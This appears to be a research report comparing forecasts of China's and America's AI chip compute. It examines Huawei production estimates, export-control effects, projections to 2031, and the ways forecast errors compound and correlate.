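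Market-share figures also depend on what the analyst counts. Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025 at 40%, while IDC put it at 55%. IDC counted cards, and Nvidia could legally sell only weak ones in China. The table below gives rough shares under different measures. For Chinese makers, the calculations take Epoch's estimate of 530,000 H100e for Huawei and add a quarter to cover the others. They count each legally sold American card as an H20. For smuggled chips, they use Epoch's figure of 480,000 H100e for that year and assume all were Nvidia's.

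| Measure for 2025 | Chinese makers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Cards shipped (IDC) | 41% | 55% |
| Compute, legal sales only | about 65% | about 33% |
| Compute, with smuggled chips | about 44% | about 54% |

Chinese makers probably already supplied most of the compute that companies could legally buy in 2025. Bernstein's 40% falls between Nvidia's share of legal compute and its share of cards. A share of spending could easily fall there too, because stronger chips cost more, but usually less than in proportion to their speed. The two figures for Nvidia may therefore both be correct. IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards is higher than the number of H20s that China is thought to have bought, so it must include other models. If those were weaker than the H20, Nvidia's share of compute was even lower.

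Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to roughly 8% in the coming years. Tom's Hardware attributes the expected fall to US restrictions and to pressure on domestic vendors to cover up to 80% of demand. Nvidia's share has fallen so far, but the speed of the decline depends on decisions by US and Chinese officials, which forecasts of Huawei's production do little to predict.

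Morgan Stanley projected that China would be 82% self-sufficient in AI chips by 2027. It is too early to judge the projection, but it could come true even if Chinese companies are severely short of compute, as long as Beijing keeps Nvidia out. It could also fail even if Chinese factories do well. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards from Nvidia. If those all arrived in one year, and Chinese makers shipped twice as many cards as in 2025, the Chinese share of cards would be only about 52%. The Chinese share of compute would be much higher, because the Nvidia cards are weak.

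### The 70% goal

In 2015 the Chinese government's *Made in China 2025* plan set a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in core components by 2025, which officials and analysts widely applied to semiconductors. The goal covered all kinds of chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. In January 2021 the market research firm IC Insights forecast that factories in China would supply about 19% of the country's chip market in 2025, up from about 16% in 2020.

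TechInsights later estimated China's self-sufficiency at about 23% in 2023. If TechInsights and IC Insights define self-sufficiency similarly, the IC Insights forecast was somewhat too low, since China passed the forecast level two years early. The official goal was too high by a factor of three. IC Insights had projected a slow trend forward, while the goal required the share to more than quadruple in five years.

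IC Insights counted all chips made in China, including those from plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own there. Companies headquartered in China supplied only about 6% of the market in 2020. The 6% figure is more useful for forecasting what China could make under tighter export controls, but people usually compared the larger IC Insights figure with the 70% goal.

Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI cards sold in China in 2025, a far higher share than for chips as a whole. Export controls had pushed Nvidia's best products out of the country, and Beijing was telling state-funded data centres to buy domestic cards. Neither policy applied to most other chips, so the AI figure is a poor guide to China's progress in semiconductors generally.

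### Roadmaps that moved

Forecasts of the gap between the best American and Chinese chips depend on the dates and speeds in company roadmaps, and companies in both countries have changed their roadmaps. In September 2025 Huawei published a three-year plan that scheduled the Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. It had the 950PR in volume production in early 2026, on schedule, and has since moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027.

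CFR used the original date to predict that Huawei wouldn't have a chip faster than the H200 until the end of 2027, and that the chip wouldn't be widely available until 2028. If Huawei keeps to the new date, the prediction will be off by most of a year, though launching a chip is much easier than making it in volume.

The new launch date also changes the forecast gap for 2027. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's by then, based on 17,500 TFLOPS for Rubin and 1,000 for the 950. Rubin would be less than 9 times as fast as the 960DT, which has 2,000 TFLOPS. The new date halves the gap for most of a year, so the forecast depends on which month the forecaster chooses.

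By contrast, Nvidia's dense racks of its next chip, the Rubin Ultra, have slipped from 2027 to 2028, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. The chip may also be slower than forecasters expected. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said that Nvidia's late-2027 chip would have 26 times the performance of the one Huawei would release that year. If he meant Huawei's 960, Nvidia's chip would have to be about three times as fast as Rubin. Epoch's central estimate is that the Rubin Ultra will be only 9% faster than Rubin, which would make it about 9.5 times as fast as the 960, though Epoch allows for up to twice Rubin's speed.

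By December, McGuire's figure for the second half of 2027 had already fallen to seventeen. Changes by both companies since his interview have narrowed the gap in chip speed for 2027. This is mostly bad luck for the forecasters, since another year could just as easily bring a delay at Huawei. They could have avoided some of the error by treating launch dates as uncertain. Huawei's roadmap gave a single quarter for each chip, and CFR used those quarters unchanged in its charts.

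### Which way the errors ran

Most forecasts of Huawei's output were too low, typically by half or more. The clear exception is CFR's high case for 2026. CSIS's forecast that China would have 1.9 million Ascends at the end of 2025 may be another, since Patel and colleagues estimate that a total of 1.3 million shipped in 2024 and 2025. Ascends sold before 2024 could account for part of the difference.

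A surprising amount of the error was in estimates of current production. CFR's median case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in a year that had only weeks left, so the miss didn't come from predicting growth. With good shipment data, Patel and colleagues were almost exactly right about 2025, but their forecast for 2026 was about a fifth of the later estimate.

Most of the low forecasts were wrong because forecasters identified the scarcest part, estimated the supply they could see, and assumed that Huawei had no other. In 2025 they left out dies from TSMC, and in 2026 they left out foreign or slower memory. Huawei doesn't publish its sources of supply, and some were illegal, so forecasters tended to find out about them only after Huawei had used them.

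Politics might explain some of the bias. Kessler was defending export controls that his department administers, and CFR and IFP both argued for keeping them, a case that is easier to make if Huawei looks weak. But Patel and colleagues wanted stricter controls and published the highest number for 2025. People who argue that Huawei is strong have made fewer claims that can be scored, because statements such as Huang's "right behind us" don't contain a number.

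Doubling the next estimate won't correct for past underestimates, because the stockpile of foreign memory that raised Huawei's output in 2026 should be gone by the end of the year.

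## Current projections for 2027 to 2031 compared

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) forecast that the compute Chinese companies can use would grow from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. More than two fifths of that increase would come from rented foreign chips, which Washington began to restrict in November. Other current projections run as far as 2031 and put China's share of some larger total at between 1% and 30%, mostly because forecasters count different things.

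### The Institute for Progress forecast

According to ServerNews, IFP adds up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud computing. IFP expects rented compute to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and about 65% of the 2027 total to run on chips designed in the United States. ServerNews gives no ranges for these figures.

The 65% comes to 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American designs, the other 2.9 million would be chips smuggled or legally imported into China. Chinese designs would add 3.1 million H100e. ChinaTalk counted 0.9 million H100e of Chinese-made chips at about the end of 2025, and Epoch's estimates imply another 1.1 million in 2026. To reach 3.1 million, Chinese factories would have to add only 1.1 million in 2027, the same as in 2026. This fits Epoch's view that a memory shortage will hold Huawei back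 once its foreign stockpile is gone.

IFP's starting figure is also close to the Chinese government's count once remote access and smuggled chips are subtracted. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a further fifth to smuggling. Taking both away from 4.6 million leaves about 2.7 million H100e. China officially had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), which is 2.6 million H100e if the figure is in FP16. This suggests that the official count leaves out most smuggled chips, though the match could be a coincidence.

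IFP made its forecast before the US rule on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. The forecast's 2027 total of 8.8 million H100e would drop to 7 million if rented compute stayed at 1 million, and to 6 million if rented compute fell to zero. In Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that would serve ByteDance in Malaysia, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia.

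The rule may not hold. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and US officials will decide case by case. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* casts doubt on whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, since President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang a week after it came out. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. Beijing could release the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000, they would replace about a third of the growth in rented compute that IFP expected. Even so, 8.8 million now looks closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

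### The 16-fold lead in training compute

IFP also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents this as the ratio of the two countries' total AI computing power. That can't be right if China has 4.6 million H100e, because the United States would then have about 74 million. The whole world had only about 40 million in October 2026, assuming sales kept growing at their recent rate.

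ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the comparison more narrowly. The 16 is the ratio between the compute of the top American laboratories and that of the Chinese laboratories, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad. IFP then uses the historical relationship between compute and capability to work out that a 16-fold advantage should put American models about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time,

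lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The actual lead is about six and a half months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On this formula, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation helps Chinese laboratories about as much as having four times as many chips, a figure 80,000 Hours also gives. IFP estimated the effect from scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories gain more than this from following American ones.

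The 13-month lead is in models. The lead in hardware is much longer, because closing a 16-fold gap takes about three years when compute grows 2.5 times a year. Models catch up faster, presumably because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. ChinaTalk's claim that the remote-access rule gains the United States six months refers to compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Losing that third would raise the ratio of US to Chinese compute by half, which equals about six months of growth at 2.2 times a year. By IFP's formula, it equals about two months of progress in models.

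### National shares and the case for concentration

*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's explanation of its *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if smuggling continues at the same rate and Chinese factories expand. One reason is that, according to public reports, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and the paper estimates that export controls raise their compute costs by about 60%. Together these figures imply that American companies were buying about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, somewhat above the ratio of five between the 2024 shares.

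It cites a census that found the same split, evidently the one by Pilz and colleagues, though that census gives China at most 11% when measured in H100e. IFP's figures also imply a share that is below 15% and falling. China's 4.6 million H100e would be about 11% of a world stock of 40 million. By the end of 2027, 8.8 million would be 7% to 9% of a stock of 100 to 125 million. China's share can fall even if its compute doubles in a year, because the world's compute is growing faster.

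The AI Futures Project argues that these national shares don't settle which country has the best AI, because many companies divide each country's chips. It estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, holds about 15% of the world's advanced chips, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. What counts for building the strongest model is the compute one project can command:

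project's share of world compute = country's share × fraction given to that project

In the scenario, Beijing begins pooling chips in 2026 and puts two thirds of China's 15% share of the world's compute into a single national effort. That effort has 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American developer. The gap between the two is therefore 1.5 to 2 times, much smaller than the fivefold gap between the countries, which is why the scenario has China only three to six months behind. The AI Futures Project considers these assumptions generous to China, because they include almost complete centralisation there and hardly any in the United States.

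The arithmetic is sound, but two thirds of China's compute is a large share to pool. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of all the compute China can use and a third of the compute suited to the most advanced models, which implies that the suitable compute is about 60% of the total. The project would need all of that and some less suitable compute as well. It would also depend on chips in foreign data centres, which Washington can now cut off. China has not begun pooling on that scale. It has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24 Chasa, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each hold their own Nvidia stockpiles.

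*Europe 2031*, the longest of the current projections, takes its method for the world total largely from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. It projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Over that period, China's share rises from 11% to about 15%. In 2031 the United States has a little under 70%, Europe about 5%, and the rest of the world about 11%.

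The Chinese figure comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, so it is not independent support for the earlier 15%. It is also a share of gigawatts, and if Chinese chips remained as inefficient relative to others as they are now, that share would equal only about 7% of the world's H100e in 2031.

### Chinese projections for 2030

IDC and Inspur have again raised their forecast of China's AI computing power. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that they expect 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026 and 10,524 in 2030, with growth of 50.3% a year from 2025. Their previous edition forecast 1,460 exaflops for 2026. The official count passed the new 2026 figure in September, but IDC and Inspur's 2025 base is about 14% below the official one, so their own count may have passed it a little later.

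Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a state research centre for the information industry, gave a similar figure at a conference in Hunan. He expects China to have nearly 10,000 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030, or about 10 million H100e in FP16, with 85% of it used for inference. Reaching that total would take growth of only 37% a year from September 2026, compared with 146% in the twelve months before. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports a national plan for the same roughly fourfold increase. The plan's target may be easy to meet, as the government's 2025 target was.

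These figures are hard to reconcile with Europe 2031. Its 15% share for China would mean about 56 gigawatts of Chinese AI data centres. At 2,100 watts per H100e, the rate at Huawei's Horinger site, that would power 26 million H100e, or more with more efficient chips. Liu's 10 million would reach only about 14 million in 2031 if it grew 37% a year.

Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, expects China to have a far larger share. According to *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), he told a conference in September that China has 21% of global computing capacity and the United States has 46%, and that China's share will reach 30% by 2030. His figures are for computing capacity in general, which probably includes ordinary servers.

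### The projections side by side

The table converts nothing except where it says so. Epoch's figures and the figure from CFR are the production forecasts already described.

| Forecaster | Year | Quantity | What is included | Unit | Value | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, high case | 2027 | Production | Huawei against Nvidia | Total processing performance | 2% | Huawei makes 4 million chips |
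| Epoch AI | 2028 | Production | Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, against Nvidia | H100e | 1% | No stockpiled or smuggled memory |
| IFP | End of 2027 | Access | Chinese-made, imported, smuggled and rented chips | H100e | 8.8 million | Rented compute nearly triples |
| IFP | 2026 | Laboratories' compute | Top US laboratories against Chinese ones, with rented chips | Ratio | 16 | Chinese chips stay dispersed |
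| AI Futures Project | To 2027 | Stock | Advanced AI chips, some of them smuggled | Share of world | China 15%, US 75% | Weak controls, steady smuggling |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | Stock | AI data centres | Gigawatts | China about 15%, US under 70% | World growth slows to 1.25 times a year |
| IDC and Inspur | 2030 | Stock | AI chips in China | Exaflops, probably FP16 | 10,524 (10.6 million H100e) | 50.3% growth a year |
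| Liu Wenqiang | 2030 | Stock | AI chips in China | Exaflops, probably FP16 | Nearly 10,000 (10 million H100e) | Inference takes 85% |
| Wu Hequan | 2030 | Capacity | Probably all computing | Share of world | China 30%, from 21% | Not stated |

The 2%, 15% and 16 figures can all be true at once. CFR's 2% covers only Huawei's output in 2027, which would be 1 to 2 million H100e depending on how much Nvidia makes, while the 15% also covers earlier years, other Chinese makers and imports. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That is higher than Epoch's ratio of 25 for Nvidia to Huawei, and would fit a count that leaves out Huawei chips with foreign memory.

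The 16 follows from the national ratio and from how each country divides its chips:

ratio between laboratories = national ratio × (share of US compute in its top laboratories / share of Chinese compute in its laboratories)

If the United States has 72% of 40 million H100e and China can use 4.6 million, the national ratio is about 6. A ratio of 16 between laboratories then implies that the top American laboratories' share of their country's compute is about 2.5 times the top Chinese laboratories' share of theirs. The AI Futures Project starts from a similar national ratio but gets a laboratory ratio of 1.5 to 2, because it assumes that compute will become more concentrated in China than in the United States. The largest difference in the table, between 16 and 2, therefore depends on assumptions about Chinese industrial policy, which can't be tested by counting chips.

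The forecasts still disagree somewhat after adjusting for their different definitions. If the world has about 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's 15% would be 15 million, compared with IFP's 8.8 million, which already includes rented chips.

### Whether the gap will close, and whether it matters

The AI Futures Project makes the main case that China could catch up by 2030. It expects that under weak enforcement, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 as China starts to mass-produce its own chips, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead to 2035 and beyond. This forecast is about the AI race, which China could narrow by pooling its chips long before its total compute matched America's. To close a fivefold gap in total compute in three years, China would need an annual growth factor 1.7 times America's. None of the production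 models described here comes close to that. Even in Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei makes less than a fifth as much in 2030 as Nvidia is due to make in 2028.

Slower growth in American compute would help China more. If China's compute grew 50% a year, as IDC and Inspur expect, and American compute grew 25%, the rate Europe 2031 projects for the world by 2031, a fivefold gap would still take almost nine years to close.

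Others think the gap is already smaller than it looks. Researchers at China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, project that China will spend $220 billion on AI in 2026 and the United States $840 billion. China's spending would be about a quarter of the US total, compared with an eighth when only the capital spending of the large technology companies is counted, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). The correction is fair for spending, but Chinese companies pay more for compute. At the AI Futures Project's 60% premium, a quarter of the spending buys about a sixth of the compute. The Chinese total also includes $60 billion for training and running models, some of which may pay for the use of chips already counted as capital spending.

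There is more evidence that the gap will widen over the next year or two. IFP's figures imply a falling Chinese share even before the rule on remote access, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Tencent has warned that its next models will take longer. A person familiar with the laboratory Moonshot told Reuters that losing all foreign compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a capability lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants these policies, but the lower end of its range is close to the 13 months that IFP gets from compute alone.

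The most basic objection is that national totals predict little about AI capability. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14, while the gap in compute was many times larger. The link is weak because, under IFP's formula, halving the compute ratio shortens the lead by only about three months, though it would take an enormous number of chips. Liu's projection also implies that 85% of China's AI compute will be used to run models by 2030, leaving about 1.5 million H100e for training.

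Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* said in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that the American advantage in total compute would still matter for deploying AI across the economy. China did not catch up on Epoch's index, where every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Heim's argument about deployment is the better reason to track national totals. CSIS instead concludes that analysts should watch whether China can put enough chips in one place.

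### What can be checked, and when

Several of these claims can be checked at the end of 2026 or of 2027.

| Date | Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's compute (Epoch AI) | Nvidia's accounts to January 2027 and IDC's count of Ascends |
| End of 2026 | China has 2,576.5 exaflops (IDC and Inspur) | Their next edition; the official series has already passed it |
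| End of 2026 | China has begun pooling chips in one national project (AI Futures Project) | One project with a large share of the 4.6 million H100e |
| End of 2027 | China can use 8.8 million H100e, 2.8 million of them rented (IFP) | New tallies by ChinaTalk or Epoch, and licences under the remote-access rule |
| End of 2027 | China has 15% of advanced chips and the US 75% (AI Futures Project) | Epoch's data on chip ownership, with smuggled chips added |
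| End of 2027 | Huawei makes at most 2% of Nvidia's compute (CFR) | The same sources as for 2026 |

The CFR claim may be the hardest to call. Epoch's figures for 2026 and 2028 suggest that Nvidia will make about 48 million H100e in 2027, half of what CFR's paper implied. Two per cent of 48 million is just under 1 million. Huawei would exceed that by raising its 2026 output by about a tenth, though the loss of its foreign memory could prevent this.

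DeepSeek may provide another test in 2027. People familiar with its work told reporters that it is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If the training succeeds, forecasters would have less reason to discount Huawei's Ascend chips for weak software. IFP's figure of 16 will be the hardest to check, because it depends on how much compute each laboratory has, which few disclose.

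## Why errors grow with each year ahead

The range of plausible gaps widens quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by a research firm that follows China's economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the big US cloud companies, the gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027. If it enforces strict controls, the gap is 12-fold that year. By 2030, the gap under these two policies ranges from 3-fold to 17-fold, depending on how well Chinese chip factories do. The highest figure is 1.7 times the lowest in 2027 and 5.7 times the lowest in 2030.

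### Growth rates compound

A stock that doubles every year is 8 times larger after three years, and one that triples is 27 times larger, a 3.4-fold difference. Both rates are plausible for AI chips, since Epoch's data show the world's stock tripling in 2025 and growing 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. In general,

error factor after n years = error in the starting stock × (assumed growth / true growth)^n

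This formula assumes that the forecaster is wrong about growth in the same direction every year. If the yearly errors were independent, some would cancel out and the exponent would be √n instead of n. The 3.4-fold difference after three years would then be about twofold. Errors in chip forecasts probably persist, because a new factory or a spending boom lasts for years.

An accurate count of today's chips also helps a forecast less with each year ahead. If the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, the chips that exist now will make up 1/*g*^n of it after *n* years. At 2.5-fold growth, that share is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

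An error in the starting level also persists in every later year. IDC and Inspur's latest forecast of China's AI computing power in 2026 is 76% above their previous one. If growth is steady after 2026, their new forecast for 2028 is 87% above the old one. Most of the revision came from the starting level. Global Times reports that they also raised their annual growth rate from 46.2% to 50.3%, but that increase would add only 15% over five years, and the older rate covered different years.

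### Uncertain inputs multiply

Huawei's output from Chinese memory is the product of four main inputs: the number of HBM wafers, the working memory per wafer, Huawei's share of it, and the compute per gigabyte. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way. If the errors are independent, their logarithms add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

ln(total factor) = √[ln(f₁)² + ln(f₂)² + ln(f₃)² + ln(f₄)²]

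If each of the four inputs has an error factor of 1.5, the total has an error factor of 1.5², or 2.25, when the errors are independent, and 1.5⁴, or about 5, when they all go in the same direction. Epoch expects Huawei to make roughly 1 million H100e in 2028, so the range is 0.44 to 2.25 million in the first case and 0.2 to 5 million in the second. The actual uncertainty is probably between the two, because the inputs affect each other. For instance, a factory that processes more wafers learns faster, so its yield tends to rise too. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total error factor would be 3.6.

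Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the least certain input. If one of the four inputs is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the others by a factor of 1.5 each, the result is uncertain by a factor of 3.7. Learning the other three exactly would only reduce that to 3, while reducing the uncertainty in the worst one to a factor of 1.5 would lower it to 2.25.

When a forecaster divides by an uncertain number, an error of a given size changes the result more if that number is small. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate divides 558,000 H100e by the share of China's chips in use, and notes that one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000. That figure is an average over its range of 10% to 30%. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000, while going from 29% to 30% lowers it by only about 60,000.

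Adding estimates together has the opposite effect, because independent errors partly cancel. Epoch AI split its smuggling estimate for 2025 into the periods before, during and after the US restrictions on the H20, but modelled 2024 as a single period. Drawing a separate random value for each 2025 period would have made that year's estimate look more certain than 2024's, so Epoch added a random shock that all three periods share. Forecasters who add up estimates for several years or several sources of chips need a similar correction.

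### Errors that the formulas miss

The formulas assume that the model is right and only its inputs are wrong. Each of these events changed the model, or could:

- **A new rule or purchase ban:** IFP's forecast that rented compute would nearly triple, which ServerNews reported, came weeks before Washington restricted the rentals, and Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved.
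- **A different limit:** Epoch AI assumes that memory limits Huawei through 2028, so its figures become upper bounds if logic dies run out first.
- **Hidden supply:** in September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.
- **A new yardstick:** IFP put the American lead in compute made in 2026 at 21 times or 49 times, depending on whether it rated Blackwell chips in FP8 or FP4.

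Epoch published the Malaysian figures five months after its main smuggling estimate. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion of servers would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may already be in Epoch's list of cases, so the discovery may not raise the total. Such discoveries usually raise estimates of China's compute, though, because analysts are more likely to have missed chips than to have counted chips that don't exist.

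The chance of at least one such change grows with distance:

P(at least one change in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Washington has made at least one major change to its chip controls every year since 2022. Even if the chance of a major change in any one year were only 50%, the chance of at least one would be 75% over two years and 97% over five, so a forecast for 2031 that assumes today's rules will almost certainly have the rules wrong. Rhodium Group therefore publishes a result for each of two policies, though it thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between them.

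### Which inputs move the 2028 gap most

A simple model shows how much each input matters. The table below is an illustration that combines published figures with round assumptions, and not a forecast. It compares the new Nvidia compute that goes to the United States in 2028 with the new compute that Chinese companies can use:

gap = (Nvidia's output × 72%) / (Chinese-made + smuggled + licensed + newly rented compute)

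Epoch expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100e, so the United States gets about 72 million. Chinese companies get 3 million H100e in the starting case:

- 1.5 million from chips with Chinese HBM
- 0.4 million from chips with slower memory
- 0.5 million from smuggled chips, about the same as in 2025
- 0.1 million from licensed imports
- 0.5 million from newly rented chips

The gap is therefore 24-fold. Each row changes one input and leaves the others alone.

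| Input | Range | Gap | Highest gap / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth from 2026 | 1.5 to 2.5 times a year, instead of 2.1 | 12 to 35 | 2.8 |
| Chinese HBM wafers | Half to double | 16 to 32 | 2.0 |
| Licensed exports | None to 1 million B300s | 13 to 25 | 1.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.2 to 2.5 million H100e | 14 to 27 | 1.9 |
| Newly rented compute | None to 1.8 million H100e | 17 to 29 | 1.7 |
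| Chinese HBM yield | 30% to 70%, instead of 50% | 20 to 30 | 1.5 |

In SemiAnalysis's figures, which Epoch AI uses, the share of CXMT's DRAM wafers that goes to HBM rises from 8.6% in 2026 to 20% in 2028. This rising share accounts for about 70% of the growth in HBM wafers, so the forecast depends more on how CXMT divides its capacity than on how fast it expands. A one-year delay at CXMT would roughly halve the number of HBM wafers. Doubling the number would require CXMT to give HBM 40% of its DRAM wafers.

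The yield range is meant to cover slow and fast progress. According to Hindustan Times, only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 output is usable now, so even 30% in 2028 would be an improvement.

The high case for smuggling uses Epoch's 2025 estimate of about 280,000 chips but assumes they are all Rubins. Smugglers could therefore bring in five times as much compute without moving more chips. The low case is the bottom of Epoch's range for 2025. It could become more likely, since Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

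The ranking depends on the range assumed for each input. If Washington and Beijing allowed 3 million B300s instead of 1 million, the gap would fall to 7, and licensed exports would matter more than anything else in the table. The order is different when each input is off by the same small percentage. A 10% error in Nvidia's output always moves the gap by 10%, while a 10% error in Chinese HBM moves it by about 5%, because chips with Chinese HBM are half of what Chinese companies get.

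The gap would range from about 3 if every input favored China to about 99 if every input went against it. With independent errors, the range is roughly 8 to 44. Even the case with the most Chinese memory would need only about a third of the advanced logic capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027, so logic dies would probably not be the limit. The model leaves out Google, Amazon and AMD, whose chips would raise the gap.

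Forecasts of market share depend just as much on licensing decisions. Hindustan Times reports that the bank UBS expects Chinese firms' share of China's AI processors to rise from 40% in 2025 to almost 90% in 2028. In the starting case here, Chinese chips provide 95% of the compute that companies can legally buy, but 1 million licensed B300s would cut that to 43%.

### Whether agreement between forecasts is evidence

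Several estimates that seem to confirm each other share their inputs.

| Estimate | What it takes from others |
|---|---|
| CSIS, chips in both countries at the end of 2025 | SemiAnalysis's shipment data |
| Epoch AI, Huawei's output in 2025 | Mostly SemiAnalysis's count |
| Epoch AI, Huawei and Nvidia in 2028 | SemiAnalysis's memory wafers, for China and the world |
| ChinaTalk, China's supply | Epoch AI's sales data, including Huawei's, and the CNAS smuggling estimate |
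| Epoch AI, smuggled chips | CNAS's ranges for vendors and their sales |
| Feith, Huawei against the United States in 2026 | IFP's figures |
| Europe 2031, China's share | Work by the AI Futures Project |

Three of the seven rely directly on SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk's relies on it indirectly through Epoch. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. This repeats IFP's estimate, so it adds no evidence about Huawei's output.

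When an estimate changes, the estimates that rely on it have to change too. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 257,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2026 and 490,000 in 2030. The SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch used a year later imply about 350,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2028, so CXMT reaches about the same level two years sooner. Some of the difference may come from counting capacity instead of output.

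A rough formula shows how much agreement is worth. If *k* estimates are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, they contain as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for compute forecasts, but it must be high among those that use the same wafer figures.

An error in data used for both countries distorts the ratio between them less than an error in data used for only one. Epoch estimates both Huawei's and Nvidia's output from SemiAnalysis's wafer data, so an error that inflates both by the same percentage leaves the ratio unchanged. An error in the figures for CXMT alone would affect the ratio directly.

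Forecasters also review one another's work. Epoch AI compares its smuggling estimate with those from CNAS and ChinaTalk, and thanks Erich Grunewald, Tim Fist and Aqib Zakaria, who made those estimates, for their feedback. It also thanks Konstantin Pilz, who led the census of AI supercomputers. These reviewers know where mistakes are likely, so their feedback probably improved Epoch AI's estimate. But its closeness to the CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if the three were independent.

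Better confirmation comes from sources that don't rely on American wafer estimates. Feith points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that limited access to advanced chips is a major constraint, though they may exaggerate, perhaps to persuade Beijing to allow more imports. The high price of H200 servers in mainland China also points to a shortage. Neither the statements nor the price shows how large the gap is.

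### How wide the ranges should be

Research on other technologies gives some idea of how fast errors should grow. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the cost histories of 53 technologies, made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what followed. They modelled each trend as steady exponential change with random shocks. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm is proportional to

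√(n + n²/m)

where *n* is the number of years ahead and *m* the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true growth rate. Epoch's count of AI chips begins in 2022, so there were about four years of data at the end of 2025. With *m* = 4, the typical error doubles between one and three years ahead and triples by five. A forecast that is usually within a factor of 1.2 after one year would usually be within a factor of about 1.45 after three years and 1.7 after five. Real errors could grow faster, because this model has no export controls in it.

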